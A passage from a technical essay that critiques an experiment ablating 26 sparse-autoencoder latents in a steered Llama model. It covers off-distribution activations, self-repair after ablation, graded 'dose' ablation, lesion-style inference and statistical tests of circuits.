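Whether this matters depends on what the next layer does with the change. If the layer multiplies the stream h by a matrix W, and the disturbance v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the disturbance has no effect there. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. A disturbance is "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use, since these can produce the behaviour that the experimenter expected and so seem to confirm a false hypothesis. A disturbance can also undermine one claim without affecting another. Subtracting 26 latents makes restarts rarer however the effect comes about, but the claim that these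 latents help to produce restarts in the undisturbed network could be false if the effect came from the disturbance.

Researchers can check whether an intervention pushes activations outside their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for several interventions on the model Gemma 3, using the natural variation across 3,000 trials for comparison. The length of the activation vector stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times its original value, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine with the original vector, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.99, but the natural range starts at 0.997, so some interventions may have changed the vector's direction more than natural variation does. The interventions also disturbed the activations about equally at several token positions but changed the model's stated confidence at only one. This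 is stronger evidence, because a general disruption should have had an effect at all of them.

Another precaution is to remove a direction around its average. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that determines which language a model writes in, uses the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where μ is the average activation and d is a direction of length 1. After this step, the stream's reading along d is μ·d, its average value, instead of zero. As a control, the study adds random vectors of the same length as its targeted steering push. In the Llama experiment, the equivalent would be to subtract, at each token, a random vector exactly as long as the combined contribution of the 26 latents.

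Replacing an activation with any single value tests only one of a range of possible interventions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that zero and mean ablation both remove an amount of a component's signal that varies from prompt to prompt and that the experimenter does not control.

### Why zero is less strange for a latent

Much of the criticism of setting activations to zero concerns neurons and heads that are nearly always active. A given latent, however, is usually at zero already. The autoencoders that Li and Subramani used for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 latents per layer, of which around 100 are active on a typical token, so the average latent is at zero on more than 99 per cent of tokens. Each latent has a threshold, and the autoencoder sets any activation below it to exactly zero.

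For such a latent, setting the activation to its average would be a stranger choice than setting it to zero. The sentence-end latent's activation averages 0.013 on off-topic text, so holding it there would make the latent faintly active at every token, including those in the middle of a word.

McKenzie and colleagues' ablation is also a gentle one in two respects. Their update for latent k is

h ← h − f_k d_k

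where f_k is the latent's activation and d_k its direction, known as the decoder direction. If the latent is silent, f_k is zero and the stream doesn't change. And because the update only subtracts from the original stream, everything that the autoencoder fails to capture stays in place. The experiment thus avoids the shift that Grant and colleagues measured when they replaced the whole activation with its reconstruction.

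This only partly answers the objection. The ablation has an effect only at tokens where the latent is active, and zero may be rare at tokens like those. For example, a latent that is active at the end of almost every sentence is zero for most of the text but rarely zero at the end of a sentence. The relevant measure is therefore how often the latent is zero at similar positions in similar text, rather than across all text.

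### Removing many latents from a steered model

The Llama experiment has further complications that sparsity doesn't remove. First, the researchers removed 26 latents together. Each may often be zero, but all 26 may hardly ever be zero at once, just as the point (r, r) lay outside the circle although both of its coordinates were normal. Suppose that one latent marks sentence ends in explanations and another marks them in lists. Each is often zero, but they might never both be zero at the end of a sentence. The random sets of 26 latents partly control for this. McKenzie and colleagues matched them one latent at a time, for frequency and strength, but latents drawn at random are less likely to be active together than latents picked for responding to the same contrast.

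The activations were also abnormal before the ablation, because the researchers were steering the model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes normal activations as lying on a thin surface within the space of all possible activations. It assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from this surface, and that the rest of the network then processes them less reliably. These modelling assumptions fit the way strong steering turned Llama's answers into repetitive nonsense.

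*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Its experiments shifted a model's estimate of the average of a set of numbers. Steering in a straight line tended to distort the whole prediction, while following the curve on which the natural activations lie kept the predictions much closer to the target. The Llama team steered in straight lines, so the autoencoder received activations unlike those it was trained on, and its readings of them may be less accurate.

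Steering can also change the readings. If the team added b·s to the stream, where s is the steering direction, the stream's reading along d_k changed by b(s·d_k). Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and Llama's stream has more dimensions, so most random pairs barely interact. But the added vector was large, and learned directions aren't random. Where s and d_k overlap noticeably, subtracting the latent partly undoes the steering. This effect would be most direct if the team ablated at the layer where it steered.

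The third complication is that decoder directions overlap with one another. There are far more latents than dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles. Take two directions of length 1, d₁ and d₂, with a cosine of 0.5, and suppose the first latent has an activation of 2 and the second an activation of 3:

h = 2d₁ + 3d₂

The stream's reading along d₂ is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Removing the first latent subtracts 2d₁, which lowers the reading along d₂ to 3 even though the second latent hasn't changed. A later component that reads along d₂ was trained on streams that contained such overlaps, so it now receives a smaller signal than usual. This is true even if the lost 1 can be seen as interference, since the second latent's true activation was 3.

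With several latents, overlap can also lead to subtracting the same thing twice. Suppose that only the first latent is present, so that h = 2d₁, and that the autoencoder measures each latent as the stream's component along that latent's direction. It would then give 2 for the first latent and 1 for the second. Subtracting both contributions leaves −d₂, which points away from the second latent. Training an autoencoder discourages such false readings, and a threshold suppresses many of them, but some may remain in steered text. The published update covers a single latent and doesn't specify whether the team computed all 26 activations before subtracting or updated them one by one. The two procedures give different results if the directions overlap.

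A table of the cosines between the 26 directions would show how serious the overlap is. If nearly all the cosines are close to zero, the overlap hardly matters.

### Whether latents are parts of the model

A head or an MLP is part of the model, but a latent comes from a second network that researchers train afterwards. Llama would compute the same answers if Goodfire had never trained its autoencoder. Li and Subramani explain that they worked mainly with neurons because an autoencoder's latents are not necessarily natural units of the model and their quality isn't guaranteed.

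One sign of this is that the units depend on the size of the autoencoder. With more latents, a single latent tends to split into several more specific ones. A latent for admissions of error might become one for slips in arithmetic and another for slips in recipes. Ablating only one of these would make admissions of error look less dependent on the feature than they are. To check whether splitting affected their results, Li and Subramani used autoencoders four times as large on three tasks. The share of latents that recurred from one example to the next stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third, so splitting does not seem to have affected their results much.

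In a related problem called absorption, a specific latent represents some of what a general latent normally would. For example, a general latent might be active whenever an answer has left its topic. If a cooking latent is nearly always active with it in answers that drift into recipes, the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by using the cooking latent to represent both features. The general latent is then inactive in those answers, so ablating it would not remove their off-topic signal. Ablating the cooking latent would, even though its label doesn't mention that signal.

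Autoencoders also leave a good deal out. They describe an activation as

h = (sum of latent contributions) + e

where e is the reconstruction error. On Li and Subramani's task prompts, the error contained 6 per cent of the variance at the lowest layer of Gemma-2-2B and 53 per cent at layer 22 of 26. More than half of the variation at that depth was therefore out of reach of any experiment on the latents. There is no comparable figure for Llama under steering. But if part of a consistency check there lies in e, it would survive the removal of every latent in the autoencoder, and some of the restarts that remained after the ablation could depend on it.

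The most instructive result for the Llama study comes from the name-completion task. Li and Subramani found 256 latents important in at least half of the examples. Removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent. But removing the latents most important in each individual example reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary between examples.

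The search for the 26 latents could have run into the same difficulty. It looked for latents whose activity differed between matched and shuffled pairs across 38 answers, which favours latents that many answers share. If different latents register a mismatch for different subjects, with some responding to fractions in an answer about laundry and others to laundry in an answer about fractions, the search would tend to miss them and find features of form and structure instead. Many of the 26 labels do concern formatting, transitions and the ends of sentences, but this is weak evidence because the labels are unreliable.

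Surface words can easily determine a latent's label. McKenzie and colleagues also tracked a separate group of "backtracking" latents, found by searching the labels for words such as "apologize" and "mistake". Their activity rose as a correction approached and peaked shortly after it began. The researchers see this as consistent with a model that recognizes its error and then writes corrective language. But the peak coincides with the words of apology, so latents that merely respond to such words would show it too. The earlier rise is more informative, though the model may simply be preparing to write "Wait". To separate these explanations, one could put the same words into a text without any error, such as a story where a character apologizes for being late, and see whether the latents respond as strongly.

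According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a latent needs more than a plausible label to be a good candidate for a single concept. Its strongest examples should share that concept, it should be mostly inactive elsewhere, its activity should predict what the model does next, and steering or ablating it should change the behaviour as expected. McKenzie and colleagues ablated the 26 latents only in groups, so none has passed the last test individually.

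### Latents as handles

Latents are still useful. A latent's decoder direction is a direction in the model's own residual stream, so subtracting it changes the input to every later layer. Researchers can therefore use a latent to influence the model's behaviour without claiming that the model was built from such parts. The effect is real regardless of the latent's label or how another autoencoder would have divided up the same activity.

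Li and Subramani's experiments support this modest view. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of latents were about as necessary for their tasks as circuits made of neurons, but had about a tenth as many units (226 against 2,242 on average). The latent circuits were also fairly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own latents eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of it on three multiple-choice tasks, whereas removing another task's latents eliminated 26 to 31 per cent on these four tasks. Circuits of whole heads and MLPs, which are undeniably parts of the model, showed no such difference, so latents separated the tasks considerably better.

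If intervening on the 26 latents changes how often the model restarts, that is enough to support the claim that they contribute to restarts. Calling them dedicated to consistency checking is a stronger claim, because it sets them apart from the rest of the model. Li and Subramani note that earlier work found latents to be inconsistent, meaning that autoencoders trained separately on the same model don't reliably find the same ones. A second autoencoder for Llama might spread the activity of these 26 latents over a hundred others, many of them also active in answers that contain no mistake.

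## How the rest of the network responds to an ablation

An ablation changes the residual stream that every later layer receives, so the outputs of those layers change too. This problem would remain even if the replacement value kept the stream perfectly ordinary. The part of the later layers' change that offsets the ablation is called compensation, or self-repair in much of the literature.

Measuring it requires separating two effects of a component. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds, at the end of the network, to a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Its total effect, which an ablation measures, also includes everything it changes in later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define compensation as the gap between the two:

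compensation = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant, because later components may have made up for most of the loss. An ablation can also do more damage than the component's direct effect would suggest, if later components work badly without its output. Either way, the size of the effect doesn't measure what the component normally contributes. In the Llama experiment, the disappearance of a quarter of the restarts reflects both what the 26 latents do and what the 30 or more layers above them do differently without them.

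### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case came from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads they named backup name movers took over some of the copying. Heads that normally make the right name less likely also did so less strongly. According to Rushing and Nanda, researchers first thought name movers and backups were different kinds of head, but on more varied text the backups sometimes copy names even when the name movers are intact.

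McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern with whole layers. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one attention layer at a time. In one example, the contribution of layer 20 grew when they ablated layer 18. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

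Wang's team suspected that models develop spare components because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would reward having spares. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components.

Rushing and Nanda moved from narrow tasks to general text, ablating single heads in several model families on up to a million tokens. They found compensation in many later layers, but it was partial and noisy. For the same head, compensation could be close to zero on one token and more than offset the ablation's effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

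Some of this compensation involved no other head or MLP. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head with nothing after it except this normalization,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

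Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token tested, and resample ablation did so on 91 per cent. This finding made them more cautious about their initial assumption that models repair themselves on purpose.

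### One effect from three arrangements

The other mechanism they describe is cancellation. Suppose an early component P adds 10 to a logit, and a later one subtracts 70 per cent of whatever P adds. Removing P also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. A backup could produce the same fall, either by supplying 70 per cent of whatever P no longer adds, or by switching on only when P's contribution drops below half.

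| Later component | P intact | P halved | P removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 70% of P's output | 10 − 7 = 3 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Replaces 70% of what P loses | 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Supplies 7 once P is below half | 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 7 = 7 |

Removing P lowers the logit by 3 in every row. With the subtracting component, that is exactly the difference P makes to the intact model. With either backup, P supplies the whole 10 in the intact model, so the ablation hides most of its contribution. Halving P identifies the backup with a switch, because the logit falls by 5 and then partly recovers when P is removed completely. In the other two cases, halving P lowers the logit by 1.5, so telling them apart requires looking at the later component in the intact model, where the subtracting component subtracts 7 and the backup does nothing.

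### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies mistook standing opposition for repair because complete removal gives only one point on a curve. Their experiments use pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false. The model answers "True" or "False", and the researchers measure the margin, or how far the right answer's logits exceed the wrong answer's. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only pairs that the model judged correctly.

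In each model, they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the margin. Let a be the activation of a core neuron on one prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. Their midpoint and contrast are

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The midpoint is what the two prompts have in common, and the contrast is what distinguishes them. If an experimenter sets the neuron to a value v, the dose is

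λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the activation is 3 on the prompt and 1 on its partner. Then m = 2 and Δ = −2.

| Value given to the neuron | Dose λ | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | No change |
| 2 | 0 | Halfway between the two prompts |
| 1 | −1 | The partner's value |
| 0 | −2 | Beyond the partner's value |

Zero ablation corresponds to λ = −2, so it removes the neuron's evidence that the statement is true and also moves the neuron past its value on the false statement. On the partner prompt, the contrast changes sign, so the same zero corresponds to λ = +2, beyond the neuron's normal value there. The ablated neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, but it has a value that neither statement would produce.

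The dose also depends heavily on the contrast between the two activations. If they are 2.1 and 1.9, the midpoint is still 2, but zero ablation sets λ to −20. Mean ablation gives a λ close to 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but on individual pairs in the study the magnitude of λ reached 5.1. With resample ablation, λ is near +1 if the randomly drawn donor prompt is of the same kind and near −1 if it is of the opposite kind.

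### A straight line inside a narrow range

The next step was to set the core to a series of doses and measure how later parts of the model responded. Ahmad and colleagues examined what they call directions, most of them single neurons, whose output raises or lowers the logits of words connected with truth or falsity. To find a direction's contribution E, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive E means that the direction supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose the law

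E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the direction contributes by routes other than the core, and the slope γ is its coupling to the core. A direction with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, while one with a negative γ is a counterweight, which works against that signal. A counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 has an E of −2 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 when the core takes the partner's value. Someone who saw only the first and last values might conclude that the direction had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it to compensate for the change in the core, although its slope was the same throughout.

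One neuron in Gemma-2-9B behaves much like this. It raises the logit of "wrong", and its contribution, summed over the true and false statements, rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 when the core was set to the partner's value.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A direction counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, which shows that it responds to the core but is only weak evidence that the response is a straight line. For a better test of shape, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and predicted the results at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9 per cent of a direction's range. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might do as well, since both test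 doses lie between doses used for the fit.

Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and are no longer linear. In the example with activations of 3 and 1, zero ablation lies outside the range where the law applies.

The law also applies less directly to an ordinary ablation because the researchers moved the core in opposite directions on the two prompts of a pair, whereas zero ablation gives it the same value on both. Under zero ablation, exchanging a later neuron's activation between the prompts carries none of the core's signal, and an appendix to the paper shows that the coupling cancels out of the measurement. The counterweight in the example would go from −2 to its own contribution of 1 at any dose. The formula for λ therefore describes well where an ablation puts a component, but it is a less direct guide to how much the rest of the network will change.

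In all the main experiments, the researchers used one true/false task and read the answer at a single token. They leave open whether the law holds when a model generates longer text.

They also applied the method to the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and the heads. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the supposed backups. A head already known for suppressing names that the model is about to output had by far the steepest slope. Another head at first gave a curve instead of a line, but the curve straightened when they also held the suppressing head fixed, through which the other head had received much of the core's signal. A component's apparent response can therefore depend on whether another component is free to change.

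### Reaction or standing opposition

McGrath and colleagues describe language models as "actively self-repairing", and Rushing and Nanda offer a hypothesis about how this works. An early layer would write a signal into the residual stream that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do the task would do it and then write a signal that the task is finished. If an experimenter removed that head, the first signal would remain in the stream and a later head would do the task, so no part of the network would have to detect the ablation. Rushing and Nanda found support for this when they gave the backup heads the same residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups copied names. But they also mention that some basic types of head don't seem to have backups, and they doubt that a single mechanism explains all compensation.

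Ahmad and colleagues think that the opposing components were already at work and that deletion merely releases them. As evidence, they report that the more closely a direction's input weights lined up with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Since the weights exist before the ablation, this suggests that the ablation didn't create the coupling. But the alignment also correlates with how much a direction contributes in the intact model, so it is not specific evidence about the slope.

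The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Every component of a trained network is a fixed function of its input, so even a backup is "already present" before the ablation. A negative slope doesn't distinguish the accounts either. With own = 3 and γ = −3, a direction contributes nothing in the intact model and steadily more as the core's signal weakens. It fits the law and counts as a counterweight, yet it behaves exactly like the proportional backup in the earlier table. Some of the directions in the study did contribute almost nothing in the intact model. The straight-line results are evidence against a switch for the directions tested, but opposition in the intact model has to be shown separately for each one.

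The researchers say their wider conjecture would be false if a component with almost no coupling to the core in the intact model became active after an ablation. They accept that their findings don't rule this out in other settings.

In models with two core neurons, changing both generally moved the later directions more than changing either one. The researchers say that at low doses the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects, which independent couplings would not produce. Their figures for Mistral fit this. In Gemma, however, the average response to full swaps was 0.43 for both neurons together, slightly less than the sum of the separate responses (0.34 and 0.13). The way the effects combine seems to vary between models, so the effect of a joint ablation is hard to predict from separate ones.

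### What this means for a quarter fewer restarts

If the layers above the 26 latents contain counterweights, the fall of about 25 per cent is the latents' net effect on restarts in the steered model. If those layers contain backups, the ablation understates the latents' role, and they may normally be involved in many more restarts. Neither possibility implies that the latents check for consistency.

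An experimenter could first test for a backup with graded ablation, subtracting a quarter, half or three quarters of the latents' contribution instead of all of it. If the latents shift the log-odds of a restart in proportion to how much of them remains, removing half would lower the multi-attempt rate from 7.4 to about 6.4 per cent, compared with the 5.5 per cent measured after full removal. If a backup switches on only once most of the contribution is gone, removing half could reduce restarts as much as full removal, or even more.

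As in the earlier table, a smooth response would fit either a counterweight or a proportional backup. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to find the compensating components and ablate them too. Removing a counterweight alone should make restarts more frequent, and removing it together with the latents should leave about as many restarts as removing the latents alone. Removing an inactive backup alone should change little, but removing it together with the latents should reduce restarts much more than removing the latents alone.

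McKenzie and colleagues reported a graded series for the strength of the steering but not for ablation of the latents. Such a series would need about 10,000 responses at each level of ablation, twice as many as in the main ablation, to detect a fall from 7.4 to 6.4 per cent four times out of five.

Their published averages do allow a rough estimate of where zero falls for each latent. Take off-topic text as the prompt and on-topic text as its partner. With v = 0, the formula becomes

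λ(0) = (a + a′)/(a′ − a)

| Label of the latent | Off-topic (a) | On-topic (a′) | Dose at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term definition transitions | 0.055 | 0.007 | −1.3 |
| End of complete thought or statement | 0.013 | 0.006 | −2.7 |
| Formatting tokens that structure… | 0.019 | 0.015 | −8.5 |
| Assistant response needs termination… | 0.00009 | 0.012 | +1.0 |
| The assistant is positioning itself as… | 0.007 | 0.012 | +3.8 |

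Because a latent's activation is never negative, λ(0) can't lie between −1 and +1. The best case is a latent that is inactive on the partner text, where zero is the partner's value and the dose is −1. In every other case, zero either changes nothing or goes beyond the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines. Tokens differ widely, so these averages are only illustrative, but they show that no single dose describes the whole set. Setting the first three latents to zero takes them past their on-topic level. The fourth barely changes, and the last moves further from its on-topic level.

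The nearest thing to a joint test is the experiment on 20 new questions, where the researchers removed the groups of 18 and 8 latents separately and together. If the groups worked independently, with the removal of each cutting restarts by its own proportion, removing both should have left about 6 responses with restarts, but 14 still had them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the groups backed each other up, since removing either alone would then have a small effect and removing both a large one. The result would fit restarts that need both groups, because removing either would then have most of the effect of removing both. But with counts this small, a departure this large from independence would occur by chance about one time in nine.

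## From an ablation effect to a dedicated circuit

Suppose that neither compensation nor unusual activations distort the result, and that the 26 latents really do account for a quarter of the restarts in the steered model. Getting from there to a dedicated circuit takes a further inference:

1. Explicit restarts became rarer when the experimenters removed these latents.
2. Restarts did not become rarer when they removed random latents.
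3. So these latents exist to produce restarts, and in particular to check for consistency.

The conclusion also assumes that a part can affect a behaviour more than random parts do only if that behaviour is its main function. But a latent might mark any passage that takes back or softens what came before, and the model would then use it for apologies and hedges as well as restarts. Another latent might encode what the user asked, which a consistency check would need, as would almost everything else in a good answer. A third might come after the check and turn its result into words such as "Wait, I made a mistake". Without that latent, the check could run as before and the model could return to the topic without saying so, which the judge model would not count. In each case, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

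### What lesions can show

Neuroscientists have long drawn inferences of this kind from brain injuries. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on the MOS 6502, a fully understood chip used in early home computers. They disabled its 3,510 simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games.

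Some transistors are necessary only for Donkey Kong, but they implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". Yet disabling these transistors had left two other behaviours intact, and the Llama latents have not been tested in this way. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. For a language model, the nearest equivalent might be a task that requires a comparison and little else, such as saying whether an answer fits a question.

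The chip study shows that the inference can fail, but not how often it fails in language models. A single transistor is a much smaller part of a chip than a set of 26 latents is of a language model, and the transistors, unlike the latents, were not chosen for responding to a mismatch.

Neuropsychologists try to strengthen the inference by comparing functions. In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one function and spares another. This may only mean that the impaired function is more fragile, and restarts are fragile because they depend on a narrow range of steering strengths. A double dissociation adds a second injury with the opposite pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

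*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a work on visual perception, contains a short proof of what such a pattern excludes. Suppose that two measures C and D both depend on a single process p, and that neither falls when p rises:

C = f(p) and D = g(p)

If C is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, p must be lower in condition 1, but if D is higher in condition 1, p must be higher. Since p can't be both, a single process of this kind cannot explain a double dissociation.

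That still leaves many theories that don't posit separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks whose components are not strongly separable. For instance, every unit might contribute to both speech production and comprehension but in different proportions, so that damage to one group of units mostly affects production and damage to another mostly affects comprehension.

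Researchers still disagree about what dissociations show. *The modular mind and psychiatry* treats clinical dissociations as compelling support for mental modules, but notes that the researcher Plaut dissents. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* makes a narrower case, based on a patient known as JB who had a selective deficit in verbal short-term memory. It concludes that reasoning from lesions works for that system but may not work for operations on meaning or for executive functions. Checking an answer against a question seems closer to those functions than to remembering a string of words.

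### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show how much rarer three behaviours become when an experimenter removes different sets of 26 latents.

| Behaviour (invented data) | Set A removed | Set B removed | Set C removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit restarts | −25% | −25% | 0 | 0 |
| Apologies when there is no error | −25% | 0 | −25% | 0 |
| Hedging in factual answers | −25% | 0 | −25% | 0 |

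Restart counts alone do not distinguish A from B, because ablating either one reduces restarts by a quarter, more than ablating the random set does. The other rows show that A has a general role in qualifying or taking back statements, whereas B selectively affects restarts. B and C together form a double dissociation.

McKenzie and colleagues measured restarts and the quality of first attempts, but not apologies or hedging, so their latents could resemble either A or B. One of the 26 latents is labeled as relating to hesitation and uncertainty markers, which makes A a real possibility, though the labels are unreliable. Even a result like B would not show that the latents check for consistency, because they might only produce the words of a restart.

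The zeros in the table would need as much evidence as the reductions. With about 4,875 responses per condition, as in the main Llama ablation, the 95 per cent interval for the change in a behaviour found in half of all responses is about ±2 percentage points, which would rule out all but a small change. For a behaviour found in 2 per cent of responses, the interval is about ±0.56 points, more than a quarter of the rate. An experimenter could observe no change even if the ablation had made the behaviour 25 per cent rarer.

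### What the random control compares

Removing random latents did not reduce restarts, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop that followed removal of the chosen latents. The earlier worry remains that the chosen latents were more active during steering.

The random control doesn't test whether the chosen latents also contribute to related behaviours. Latents drawn at random from tens of thousands will mostly concern particular subjects, such as Hawaiian tourism. A set of general features for hedging and apologizing would easily affect restarts more than those would, just as A does in the invented table. A more demanding control would use latents involved in related behaviours. The same search tool could find them by comparing hedged answers with confident ones, or apologetic answers with neutral ones. The experimenter could then remove each set and measure the effect on all the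 behaviours.

The choice of control also matters in other kinds of interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without correction for the large number of comparisons, standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The equivalent test for an AI interpretability method is to apply it to a network with random weights. One such test used simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomly initialized copies of the model.

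The paper recommends repeating the analysis on B control versions and calculating

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

where k is the number of controls that do at least as well as the real case. With only three random sets, as in the Llama experiment, p can't fall below the one in four noted earlier. Twenty sets would allow a value of 0.048.

A model with random weights would be useless as a control for restarts because it writes gibberish. Shuffled labels, another control on the paper's list, would work better. The experimenter would randomly label question-answer pairs as matched or mismatched, have the search tool return 26 latents, and remove them. If restarts fell as much as they did with the original 26 removed, the original effect would be due to the kind of latents this search tends to find, rather than to their response to a mismatch.

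### Turning latents on and swapping them

The sufficiency test proposed earlier, which raises the latents' activity during a good answer, should not raise it above the levels seen in off-topic answers. If the model then broke off and apologized for an error it hadn't made, that would be evidence that the latents could cause a restart in that context. But the same would happen if they merely promoted the word "Wait", so the experimenter would also need to observe their natural activity. If the latents carry the output of a check, their activity should stay low in good answers, however those answers are worded, and should be high in bad answers even when no restart follows.

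An interchange test is a more direct way to find out what information a component carries. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers first write down a simple algorithm and decide which activations correspond to each of its variables. They then copy those activations from one run of the network into another and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

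The algorithm for a consistency check might compare the question's topic with the answer's topic, store the result as R, and make a restart more likely if R is "mismatch". Suppose the model was asked about probability but has written about body positions. The table gives the expected effect of replacing the latents' activations at that point with activations from another run. The last column assumes that the latents represent only the answer's topic, and that a body-position signal happens to encourage restarts.

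| Source of the new activations | If the latents carry R | If they carry the answer's topic |
|---|---|---|
| Yoga question, body-position answer | Restart less likely | No change |
| Yoga question, probability answer | No change | Restart less likely |
| Probability question, probability answer | Restart less likely | Restart less likely |

The two hypotheses predict different results in the yoga rows but the same result in the last row, so copying activations from a good answer to the same question would not distinguish them. Because restarts are rare, measuring the probability of "Wait" and similar words at the end of a sentence would be more efficient than generating thousands of full responses.

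A latent that turns the result into words would also pass this test, because it carries R too. One could rule this out by asking the model whether the answer fits the question and checking whether the same swap changes its "yes" or "no". Even then, the latents might only transmit a result that other components compute. Finding those components requires tracing the connections, and McKenzie and colleagues call patching across several layers the natural next step.

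### Testing a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual expectations of a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the isolated circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. This tests completeness, since any relationship means that the circuit left out something relevant.
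- Minimality: every connection should matter. To find out how little a useless connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting them.

They also used two more lenient tests, which compare the circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits of a given size. It passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing at least 90 per cent of random circuits of the same size.

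The researchers applied the strict tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers whose weights were compiled from a program, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models, and each performs one task: continuing a repeated sequence (induction), completing a sentence with the right name, completing a date range with a later year, or predicting the next variable name in a program's documentation. For these four, the last column of the table below shows the partial necessity test against random circuits from the whole model.

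| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The random control in the Llama experiment is closest to the test of partial necessity. The circuits for names and years passed that test but failed all the strict ones. About 20 per cent of the connections in the name circuit and 50 per cent of those in the year circuit were unnecessary. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from altered sentences, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit, for both tasks. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its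 quality.

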